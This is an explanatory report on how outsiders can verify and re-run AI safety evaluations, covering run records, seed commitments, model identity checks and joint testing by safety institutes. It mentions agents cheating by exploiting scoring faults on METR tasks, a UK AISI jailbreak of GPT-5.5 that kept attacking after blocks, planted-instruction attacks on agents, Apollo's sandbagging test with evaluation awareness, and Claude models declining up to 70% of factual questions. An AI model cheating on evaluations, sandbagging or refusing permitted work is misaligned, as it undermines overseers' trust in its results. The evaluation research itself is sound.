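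Open models avoid most of this problem, because anyone with a copy of the weights can keep running them. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, but a test could be re-run later only if the company also restored access to the model. An exact re-run would also require the company to have kept the classifiers and other software it used at the time.

### Checking that it is the same system

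If a model is still available, an auditor can test whether it behaves like the one the developer tested. *Model equality testing* does this with samples of output. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts, with the same settings, from a reference and from the service, and asks whether both sets could come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao and colleagues, bases the test on how similar the answers are:

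difference = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets of answers come from the same system, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, and the result is close to zero. The similarity measure counts the positions at which two texts match. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and Gao and colleagues used it to audit popular commercial services. An auditor of a closed model has no independent reference copy, but can use answers saved on the day of the original test. Comparing new answers with these shows whether the service has changed since then, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

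Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a different method, which needs a reference model on the auditor's own computer. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the reference, then works out where the service's answer ranks under the reference model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the service's answers cluster at one end of the ranking, the models differ.

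Auditors can detect much smaller changes in a model from its token probabilities than from samples of its output. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a particular first token from 0.637 to 0.627. An auditor who sees only which token the model picks would need about 36,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. If the service reports the probability itself, the auditor can see the change directly, although rounding makes the number vary a little from request to request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore averaged the reported log probabilities over repeated requests and applied a simple statistical test. They requested only one token of output at a time and detected changes as small as a single step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods.

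Such a test is cheap enough to run daily, but at the usual 5% level the auditor has to allow for about 18 false alarms a year, even if the service never changes. The method also requires the provider to report token probabilities. OpenAI still lists this option, with up to 20 candidates for each token, but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting.

If the provider shares its sampling seed, the auditor can check individual tokens. In *DiFR* (2025), the auditor runs a trusted copy of the model on the same text with the same seed and checks whether the copy would have picked the provider's tokens. Since the random draws match, an honest provider's tokens should differ only where rounding errors change the choice between nearly tied tokens. A model with rounded weights differs more often. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a version with weights rounded to 4 bits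 from the original with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered output looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so the method ranked fewer than one in a thousand pairs wrongly. The share of honest providers it would wrongly flag depends on where the auditor sets the threshold.

This is the strictest of the checks, and the hardest to use on the models that matter most to safety auditors. The auditor needs the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for closed models, and a seed from which to reproduce the random draws. OpenAI's deprecated best-effort seed does not make that possible.

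All of these checks can miss a changed safeguard. A safety classifier that acts only on harmful requests won't change answers to harmless ones, and a classifier outside the model may leave the token probabilities unchanged. Auditors should therefore include some of the safety test's own attacks among the prompts and compare how often the service blocks them from one test to the next.

### A published hash for each version

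Because a model's behaviour is only indirect evidence of which version is running, one proposal is for providers to publish an identity hash for every version they deploy. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash. Makers of operating systems already publish hashes for the components of a release so that users can check they have the same software. If the hash were part of the model's ID, an auditor who saw the same ID in two tests would know that the provider claimed to be running the same build, and could replay the test on a deterministic server.

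Under the proposal, the developer would also run its pre-release safety tests inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer that can certify which program ran there, and keep complete transcripts. It would deposit the tested model for publication at a point set in advance, such as when public models were at least as capable in every dangerous area. After publication, anyone could recompute the hash and check the transcripts. Until then, cryptographic proofs could show that the hashed model had produced certain outputs, without revealing its weights.

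A hash that identifies a hosted model would have to cover the classifiers, hidden prompts and serving software as well as the weights, because a hash of the weights alone would not change when the provider updates a classifier. This broader hash would change often, partly because providers update their safeguards to stop new attacks, and each time the auditor would have to decide whether the old results still applied. Customers cannot see which program answers their requests, so without certification by hardware or a cryptographic proof, they would have to trust the provider's hash.

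### Results that carry a date

As long as no such system exists, an auditor can treat each result on a hosted model as a measurement made on a certain date. The auditor would report that 72 of 400 attacks succeeded on a given day through a given interface, and would claim nothing about the model in general. This accurately describes what the tester observed without promising a re-run that may be impossible.

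When a hosted model changes between tests, the auditor loses the ability to contradict the developer. If a developer reports no successful attacks in March and an auditor finds twenty in May, the developer can answer that the service has changed. Neither side can settle the matter if the March version is gone. The auditor can still re-score stored outputs, but cannot run that version again to check whether the developer invented them or published only its best result.

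Changes to a hosted model also make it harder to judge a repair. If the attack success rate falls between March and May, the developer's new safeguard may have caused it, but so may any other change to the service. The developer can avoid this problem by alternating tests with and without the safeguard on the same days, so that other changes affect both versions. This comparison has to happen before the old version is retired.

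Buyers and regulators mostly want to know whether the system in use today is safe, and an earlier pass becomes weaker evidence of that with each update. A successful attack remains more useful to them because, if the transcript is genuine, the service gave a harmful answer on that day, and they can ask the developer what it has changed since.

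## What must be written down before an outsider can re-run a test

The records a developer saves during the first run determine how far the developer and an auditor can settle a dispute over a hosted model that has since changed. A judge's prompt or the order of an agent's tools is easy to save at the time but may be impossible to recover a year later.

### The run record, field by field

The table gives a run record for an invented test like the running example, with 400 attacks on an agent that runs on the tester's own server.

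| Field | Example entry | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, 16-bit weights, hash of the weights file | Confirm that both runs used the same model |
| Provider and server | Own server, program and version, type of GPU, one request at a time | Set up a server that rounds numbers in the same way |
| Harness | Commit 4be17a0, versions of Python and all libraries | Look for errors in the code, or avoid rebuilding it from a description |
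| Seeds and keys | Key for the tool order, Python hash seed, sampling seed | Replay the run |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 512 tokens per answer | Give the model the same chance to comply |
| Prompts | Full text of the system prompt and task template | Know what the model read |
| Cases | File with all 400 cases, hash of the file | Notice that the developer dropped or reworded cases |
| Safeguards | No filter, no defence prompt | Tell whether the model or a filter stopped an attack |
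| Judge | Text-search rule, version 2 | Apply the same rule to new outputs |
| Attempts | One per case | Work out the success rate of a single attempt |
| Failed runs | Server rejected 4 cases; one earlier run crashed halfway | Separate resisted attacks from attacks that never ran |
| Logs | 400 transcripts with the judge's output for each | Re-score the test without running the model |

For a hosted model, the first entries would be the exact model ID, the provider, the interface, and the date and time of the run.

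A *commit* is a saved version of the code in Git, the program that most software teams use to track changes, and its hash identifies that version. The hash does not cover later edits that the tester did not commit, or the libraries that the code loads. The harness should therefore check for uncommitted edits when it starts and note them in the record.

The limit on answer length can change a test's verdict. If a model opens with a long warning and reaches the harmful instructions only after 600 tokens, a tester with a limit of 512 tokens would record a harmless answer, while a tester with a limit of 2,048 would record a successful attack.

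The number of attempts means little unless the tester also records how they combine into one result. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time and the tester tries it nine times per case. The attack success rate is about 61% if one success is enough, below 0.1% if most attempts must succeed, and 10% if the tester averages the attempts.

If only the seeds are missing, an auditor can draw new ones and check whether the resulting rate matches the developer's within the tolerance. But a different verdict on a single case doesn't show that the developer's result was wrong, because about one verdict in seven would differ anyway for Llama-3.1-8B. Missing logs are a bigger problem, because they are the only thing left to check once a provider has retired a hosted model.

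### A record that the software writes itself

The harness should write the record, because people who fill it in by hand will forget things. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this. The tool uses language models to draft hazard analyses, which engineers prepare to find out how a system such as an infusion pump could hurt someone.

Every run produces a file with the tool's version, the Python version, the commit hash, the model, the temperature, the seed and the full command that started the run. The file also contains hashes of the two main inputs, the description of the system under analysis and the list of principles that goes into the model's prompt. For each call to the model, the tool logs the time, the settings, the number of tokens, any error, and hashes of the prompt and the answer.

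The log normally stores hashes instead of the text, so that it contains no private data. An auditor who later receives a prompt from the developer can confirm that it is the one the tool used, but cannot re-score an answer from its hash. On a server where rounding varies, a replayed answer that differs by one word also has a completely different hash, so the auditor cannot tell that the difference was trivial. The record of a safety test therefore needs the full text of the prompts and answers, stored at least where a trusted assessor can read it.

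Exact replays were useful in the researchers' own work. In an early experiment, one score jumped to its maximum. The jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment with deterministic settings, and they published the failed replication.

### What published results leave out

Public test results almost never come with this much information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 published results on 5,816 models and checked whether they reported a few basic settings. They looked only for the temperature and the limit on answer length in ordinary tests, and also for the harness, the test plan and the limits on the agent's work in tests of agents.

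Of 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one item on the list. The temperature was missing for 93.9% and the length limit for 95.6%. No agent test came with its plan or its limits. Even the other 3.5% may be impossible to replay, because the researchers did not check whether seeds, hardware or deterministic settings were reported.

On 180 pairs of model and test for which both developers and outside testers had published results, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. These figures cover only what was published, in sources such as leaderboards. A developer may have complete records in its own files, which an auditor could ask to see.

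Of the pairs of model and test, 98.2% had results from only one party. Where several organisations had published the same metric, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The researchers used this threshold for all tests and made no allowance for chance, so some of these gaps may be ordinary variation between runs, but nobody can tell which without the settings. Developer-only reporting was rarer for safety tests (0.8%) than for most other tests, and reached 15.1% for tests of agents.

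In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) checked 20 reports on leading models for details of who ran the tests and under what conditions. Developers and outside assessors published the reports between 2023 and early 2025. The team scored each report 0 (nothing), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive) on nine points, and the average score was 0.86.

| Point | Average grade | Reports with no information |
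|---|---|---|
| What the test covered | 1.25 | 0 of 20 |
| How the testers did it | 1.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Access to the system, time and money | 0.35 | 13 of 20 |
| How the testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 | 17 of 20 |

The grades measure only how openly the testers reported, so a report that disclosed it had no outside review, and explained why, could get full marks on that point. But access and payment affect what a result means. If assessors find no successful attack, it matters whether they had three days or three months, and whether the developer had switched off the safeguards for them. Only 3 of the 20 reports described the testers' backgrounds.

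An *audit card* is a template that would collect this information in one place. It would also list the changes that make the findings out of date, such as heavy further training or a replaced component. For a hosted model, an update to the safety classifier would be an obvious one to list.

### What official documents ask for

The US agency NIST published its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for technical staff who run automated tests of language models and agents. It describes the number of attempts per case as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and says evaluators should "consider" publishing results for single cases as well as averages. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

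In its comment on the draft, Princeton argues that this is too weak for safety tests. Its researchers checked transcripts of a simulated customer-service desk against a list of rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models, which the final scores did not show. They therefore want NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a precondition for judging an agent's safety.

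The NAAIMES guide for outside evaluators covers most of the fields in the table. Evaluators should record the model version, provider, commit hash, inference settings, prompt templates, scoring rules and whether safeguards were on. They should keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and note which settings they tried and discarded. An auditor can use these labels to count how many times the evaluators ran the test before they reported a result.

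The guide never mentions seeds, although NAAIMES warns about variation at temperature 0. An evaluator could follow every recommendation and still leave an outsider unable to replay the run. The guide also excludes agent tests and adversarial tests, though NAAIMES expects many of its practices to carry over to agents. Agent Security Bench is outside the guide's scope because it runs adversarial tests on agents.

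Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. As NAAIMES notes, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to be reproducible. Evaluations must also have internal validity, meaning that the result follows from the test, and external validity, meaning that it holds outside the test. Reproducibility can mean an exact replay or the same conclusion from a run with fresh seeds. An auditor should ask for both, because a developer that had picked one lucky seed could replay the run exactly but probably couldn't reach the same conclusion with fresh seeds.

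A second American draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), provides templates for describing models and datasets to the public. It leaves out whole systems, including the classifiers that filter a model's answers, because Amironesei and Dunietz consider documentation practice there too immature to standardise. They asked reviewers whether the scope should be wider. Under this draft, a developer could complete the model template correctly without mentioning the filter that stops most attacks on its product.

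### How much an audit may conclude from the record

Even with a complete record, an auditor has to trust that the developer listed every run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much an audit depended on trusting the company.

| Level | Basis of the audit | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
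| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements taken on trust | Also risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Few assumptions taken for granted, all relevant systems and processes examined | At AAL-4, that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

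Given a run record, an AAL-1 auditor could replay the listed runs and confirm that the tested system gives the reported verdicts, but could not rule out that the developer had run the test under twenty seeds and deleted nineteen of the results. Ruling that out takes evidence that the testing team cannot easily edit, such as the scheduling logs of the computers that ran the model. Brundage and colleagues list the allocation of computing power among the confidential information that auditors should see.

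The proposal also calls for auditors to define their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, use automated and reproducible procedures where possible, and protect the criteria from gaming. Each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Because a company that chooses and pays its auditor may look for a lenient one, the proposal includes standard terms of engagement and disclosure of financial ties.

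### Publishing the cases or hiding them

An auditor who wants to repeat a test needs its cases, but a developer who has the cases can train the next model to handle them. This can happen by accident, because companies collect training text from the internet, which includes published test cases. The next model then does well on those cases but may be no safer on others.

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department recommends openness by default with three exceptions. Evaluators should withhold cases with dangerous content, attack methods that would help criminals, and test sets that could end up in training data. What they may share depends on who receives it:

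- The public gets enough to understand the result, such as a description of how the evaluators built and checked the cases, perhaps with harmless made-up examples.
- Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, can get the sensitive material under suitable controls.
- The developer can get detailed findings, including the weaknesses, in order to repair them.

A run record can be split the same way. The commit hash, settings, number of attempts and number of failed cases give an attacker little help and could be public. The transcripts of successful attacks should go only to the developer and trusted assessors.

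Evaluators can also publish part of a test and withhold the rest. If they divide the cases at random, a system that has not trained on the public ones should do about equally well on both parts. Suppose 300 cases are public and 100 are hidden. If attacks succeed on 5% of the public cases and 15% of the hidden ones, the difference is unlikely to be chance. If they succeed on 5% and 10%, it could be chance, so a small hidden part detects only blatant training to the test. ISED adds that developers can use the released cases to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to withhold a large share to reduce the problem much. How large that share should be is still debated.

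The strictest arrangement is blind testing, in which a neutral organisation holds all the cases and runs the test itself. NIST (2026) started such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July. Data owners submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs them and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. It began with three tests and results for one model, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the first tests concern quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, so they measure what models can do, not how well they resist attack.

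With blind testing, readers have to trust the organisation that holds the cases instead of the developer. Shaw needed the code and the cases to find that most attacks in one test never reached the agent. If the same fault occurred in a hidden test, readers would see only a reassuring score. The holder can reduce this risk by letting a second trusted assessor inspect the harness and the transcripts. Another risk is that the provider could store the hidden cases, because the tester has to send them to the provider's servers if the model runs only there.

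Seeds are easier to publish than cases, because they only need to stay secret until the run is over. A developer who knew the tool-order key in advance could tune the agent to that order. After the run, the evaluator can publish the key so that others can replay the test, and use a new key next time. The seed of an attack generator is an exception, because anyone with the generator's code can turn it into the full list of cases. The evaluator has to protect that seed as carefully as the cases.

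### Why the party that gains should not choose the seed

In the experiments on Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B varied between hash seeds with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The best of twenty random draws is typically 1.87 standard deviations from the average, so a developer who tried twenty seeds and reported only the best would make the rate look about 3.9 points lower. That is close to the 4.8-point reduction from the reminder defence.

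The gain from choosing a seed can be larger if the test has a strict threshold. Suppose that each of 400 attacks has a 1% chance of success in any run, and that the system passes only if none succeeds. A single run passes about 2% of the time. Someone who tries twenty seeds has about a 30% chance of at least one passing run, and with a hundred seeds the chance is 84%.

A developer could search for the seed that gives the best result, and a competitor or critic could search for the worst. An auditor who hopes for another contract from the developer also has a reason to find a good one. The seed should therefore come from a procedure that none of them controls.

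One such procedure is to commit to the key in advance:

1. The auditor draws a long random number as the key and publishes its hash.
2. The developer fixes the version of the system that the auditor will test.
3. The auditor runs the test with the key.
4. The auditor publishes the key with the results, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

The developer cannot prepare for a key it has not seen, and the auditor cannot change the key after seeing the results. The key has to be long, because a short one can be worked out from its published hash. Python, for example, accepts only about 4.3 billion hash seeds, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the one that matches.

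Under this procedure, an auditor who already has access to the model can still try twenty keys privately and commit to the most convenient one, so the commitment has to come before the auditor gets access. NAAIMES describes a similar order as best practice, under the name *preregistration*. The evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start to set up the model for testing.

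Alternatively, the key can come from a public random source, as in Panossian's experiment. The evaluator announces in advance which future number will determine the key, and by what formula. The number is unknown until it appears, after which anyone can look it up, including the developer, so the tested version must be final before then.

The developer and auditor can also produce the key together. Each draws a number and publishes its hash, then both reveal their numbers, and the key is the hash of the two combined. As long as one of them drew at random and kept the number secret until the reveal, the other cannot control the key. Whoever reveals second could still work out the key, try it, and then refuse to reveal their number, so the rules should count a refusal as a failed test.

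None of these methods stops an evaluator from announcing twenty plans and publishing only the most favourable result. To prevent this, the evaluator has to register every plan in one public place and report on all of them, including runs that crashed. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, the field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for all 635 tests, though the field is part of a new format that few testers would have known about.

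Averaging over more keys also makes it less worthwhile to search for good ones. With twelve keys per reported rate, the rate's standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B falls to about 0.35 points, so trying twenty sets of twelve would take 240 runs and improve the result by only about 0.6 points.

An evaluator can commit to hidden cases in the same way, by publishing a hash of each case before the run. If the developer later disputes a verdict, the evaluator can reveal that case and prove it was in the original test, while the others stay secret. Each case needs a random number added before hashing, because otherwise a developer could hash thousands of likely requests and see which ones match.

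## How auditors re-run tests and what they have found

An auditor can begin the re-run once they have the run record and a key that neither side chose. The steps are ordered so that each one checks a possible cause of disagreement before the next adds another. If an auditor starts with fresh seeds on a new server and gets a different attack success rate, they cannot tell whether the seeds, the server or the model caused the difference.

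### A re-run from start to finish

The table follows an auditor through the 400 cases of Agent Security Bench.

| Step | What the auditor does | What a mismatch points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Compares the hash of the weights with the record, or checks a hosted model's behaviour | A different model or an updated service |
| 2. Environment | Installs the recorded versions and compares the prompts they produce with the logged ones | A different library, template or tool order |
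| 3. Floor | Runs the test twice with nothing changed | Varying batches or other instability on the auditor's server |
| 4. Replay | Uses the recorded seeds and keys, then compares verdicts case by case | Different hardware, an unrecorded setting or altered logs |
| 5. Fresh seeds | Runs the cases several times with new keys | A lucky or selected seed, or an order that favours one result |
| 6. Second judge | Applies the original judge and another one to the stored outputs | An inconsistent judge, or a result that depends on how the judge defines success |
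| 7. Transcripts | Reads a sample in full | Attacks that never arrived, leaked answers, cheating, crashes |
| 8. Comparison | Applies a tolerance rule written down before step 3 | A real difference, which steps 1 to 7 should help to explain |
| 9. Report | Lists every run, including the failed ones, and every unexplained mismatch | – |

The second step takes little compute because the harness can build all 400 opening prompts without calling the model. In the fourth step, the point where two transcripts first differ can help identify the cause. If they match for hundreds of tokens and then split where two tokens were almost equally likely, rounding is the likely cause. If most pairs differ from the first token onward, the auditor should suspect a setting or the model.

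Before testing, the auditor can set the formula for the tolerance, the number of runs and the result that will count as a failure. The tolerance itself depends on how many verdicts change between the auditor's own runs, so the auditor can calculate it only after those runs.

The fifth step catches unrepresentative results that a replay would reproduce. For Llama-3.1-8B with its tools in reverse alphabetical order, a replay would reproduce the attack success rate of 29.5%, but five runs with fresh keys would average about 38%. That difference exceeds the 2.8-point tolerance for comparing one run with five.

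### Three institutes and one model

Government institutes have tried out parts of this procedure together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on public question sets. Most of the questions measured ability rather than safety. The three belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, later renamed NAAIMES (UK AISI, 2026), which reported the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

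On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The scores still differed by more than five points:

| Institute | First score | Score after the teams compared code |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text and to the limits on answer length. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points although the model had not changed. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, which is more than the stated uncertainties of about half a point each. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples, so a different set in the British test may explain the remaining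 gap.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, the gap was larger, though nobody had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 for the American team, which asked it to reason and spent extra time improving the prompts. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. An auditor who replayed any of the three runs would probably confirm its score. In a safety test, effort spent on the attack prompts could change the attack success rate in the same way, so testers should record how long they spent on them.

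### Agents in nine languages

The network's second exercise, the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), covered tests across languages. The third tested agents, and the network published its results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

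One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information. Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. People proficient in each language then labelled what the agents had done, as did two language-model judges. On average, the safer agent behaved acceptably in 46% of tasks and the other in 23%.

Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human label in 15% to 36% of tasks and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the human labellers. In one case, a judge wrote that the agent had started the harmful task but still labelled the outcome an outright refusal. If two judges share this leniency, their agreement in step 6 is weak evidence that they are right, so an auditor also needs human labels for a sample.

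Both agents looked safer in Farsi than in English when a harmless user's task came with a planted instruction. The Canadian team, which labelled those answers, noticed that the agents often failed to operate the translated tools at all. The team suspects they were unable to carry out the attack, and expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

Singapore ran each combination of agent and language only once. With 156 tasks, a two-percentage-point difference is about three tasks, so most of the smaller gaps between languages could be due to chance.

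The other half was a capability test of how well two open models, labelled E and F, could solve hacking puzzles. Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office used 40 puzzles from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, with ten attempts at each. They agreed on a common baseline and then each team varied different settings, so this was more a study of settings than a replication.

Most settings mattered less than the teams had expected. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million added almost no solved puzzles. Temperature mattered for one model, but the publication is inconsistent about which. The list of key findings names Model F, but the detailed analysis and its figures show Model E losing accuracy at higher temperatures.

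About half of the Intercode puzzles (49% for E, 57% for F) were solved in some attempts and failed in others. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, but running ten reduced it little further.

The test environment caused some of the failures. A search of the Intercode transcripts for error messages found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one puzzle were to read "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which ruined four of ten attempts. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it all ten times.

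### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models to keep the filters from interrupting the tests.

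When asked factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made things up more often. Which company's models score better depends on whether the test penalises refusals or only wrong answers. The Claude models were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models or o3 to help with simulated misuse.

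Each company used its own tests, so the exercise counts as a robustness assessment rather than a replay. It gives little evidence on whether either company's earlier results would hold up in a re-run. The companies also did not aim for exact comparisons, because each knew its own models far better than its competitor's.

### Results that depend on the scoring

The two cases below concern capability tests, but safety tests can go wrong in the same ways. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Agents sometimes cheat on these tasks, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring code. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after people reviewed the successes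 and threw out those that came from cheating.

The choice of how to score cheating made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. Running the model again would not settle which figure to use, because the whole gap comes from how the same transcripts are scored. An auditor can calculate both figures from the logs and should report both.

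SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems with automatic checks that decide whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set), the checks rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. The company concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

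Re-running a test does not reveal faulty checks or memorised answers. The checks are ordinary programs, so they reject the same correct solution every time, and a model that has memorised an answer gives it again under new seeds. OpenAI found the faulty checks by examining the problems themselves. It looked only at problems that models often failed, so it is still unknown how many of the other 362 have faulty checks.

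The fault can also be in the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran an agent that came with TAU-bench, a customer-service test, and found that the agent's prompt contained actual cases from the test. Log analysis revealed this only after the runs had finished, and the paper removed the agent's results.

### How auditors read the logs

Reading transcripts takes time, so auditors need a plan for which ones to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how people at UK AISI, its American counterpart, METR and elsewhere analyze logs. They first decide what they want to learn, then collect the logs in a searchable database and read some by hand before building any automatic search.

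They suggest looking first at the odd cases:

- runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which may have used a shortcut
- runs that stopped near a limit or ended in a tool error
- tasks that succeeded in some attempts and failed in others
- cases that only just passed or failed

It is often enough to read about five messages on either side of the interesting moment. They advise filtering out incomplete runs when preparing the database, but an auditor should count those runs first, because a developer could hide a bad result among them.

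Keyword searches miss a lot. When a model did unexpectedly badly on hacking puzzles, Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching its messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but the models also phrased refusals in many other ways. A language model can search more flexibly, but someone has to check a sample of both the messages it flags and the ones it doesn't.

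Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the errors an auditor can accept depend on the purpose of the search. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent ever deleted a database should set the search to flag too much, because a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. An auditor who wants to estimate how often something happens has to limit false alarms as well as missed cases.

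Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on the airline tasks of the same customer-service test, measuring the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five attempts. Errors in the tasks and in the simulated customers lowered this figure by nearly 50% for leading agents. A scoring error in another test understated the ability of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. If a developer uses such tests to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, an uncorrected score would make the model look safer than it is.

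### What OpenAI learned about harnesses

A re-run normally keeps the developer's harness, which is the right choice for checking the developer's number. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to choose the harness according to the claim:

| Claim | Harness |
|---|---|
| The model can do a task | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably build |
| One model does better than another | The same harness, tasks and budget for both, or a standard set fixed in advance |
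| The safeguards hold | A set-up built for the strongest credible attack within a stated budget |

Its examples show how large the effect can be. GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks with a harness that condensed earlier steps so the model could keep track of the task. In tests by UK AISI, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score there is a lower bound on what the model can do.

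UK AISI also found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Its testers used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that kept the attack going from one message to the next, even after the model had blocked a request. A re-run of a simpler test could match the developer's result exactly and still miss this jailbreak.

When METR moved its time-horizon tests to new software, it retested models so that old and new scores would be comparable. An auditor who has to replace part of a harness can do the same on a smaller scale by running some cases on both versions.

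OpenAI now asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex when they test its models' capabilities. Because this advice comes from the company under test, evaluators have reason to try another harness as well. But a stronger harness tends to make dangerous capabilities easier to see, so in this case the advice does not obviously favour OpenAI.

Reading a model's reasoning can also show the limits of a good result. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. None of the comparison samples showed such signs. Repeating the questions would confirm the correct answers but would not show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

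### What limits auditors in practice

Outside evaluators often have only days to test a model. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The other arrangements they list range from no access before release to more than 20 working days. A week is enough to repeat Agent Security Bench many times, since each run takes a few GPU-hours at most, but it may be too short to read the transcripts, find a fault, repair the harness and run the tests again.

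Most evaluators can only send requests to a model and read its answers, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. Evaluators with this level of access usually cannot replay a test exactly. The next level adds some internal data, such as token probabilities, which reduce the noise in a measurement. Full access includes the weights. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to a model version after the developer has replaced it.

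Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or learn how to get past the safeguards, and somebody at the company has to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think that measures from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and rooms where auditors read documents on site, could control most of these risks.

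Long agent tests are expensive to repeat. One baseline of the hacking puzzles in the joint exercise can use almost 3 billion tokens per model, since it covers 119 puzzles with ten attempts each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, ten attempts at a single task can use a billion tokens, which would cost $5,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Trying a second seed or harness would add to that cost.

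Terms of service are another obstacle. Providers commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, which jailbreak tests try to do, so a researcher without special permission may lose their account halfway through a re-run. The provider's competitors face a further restriction. In August 2025, shortly before the cross-tests appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, though it said access for safety evaluations would continue. Anthropic chose to make that exception, and an auditor with less standing might not get one.

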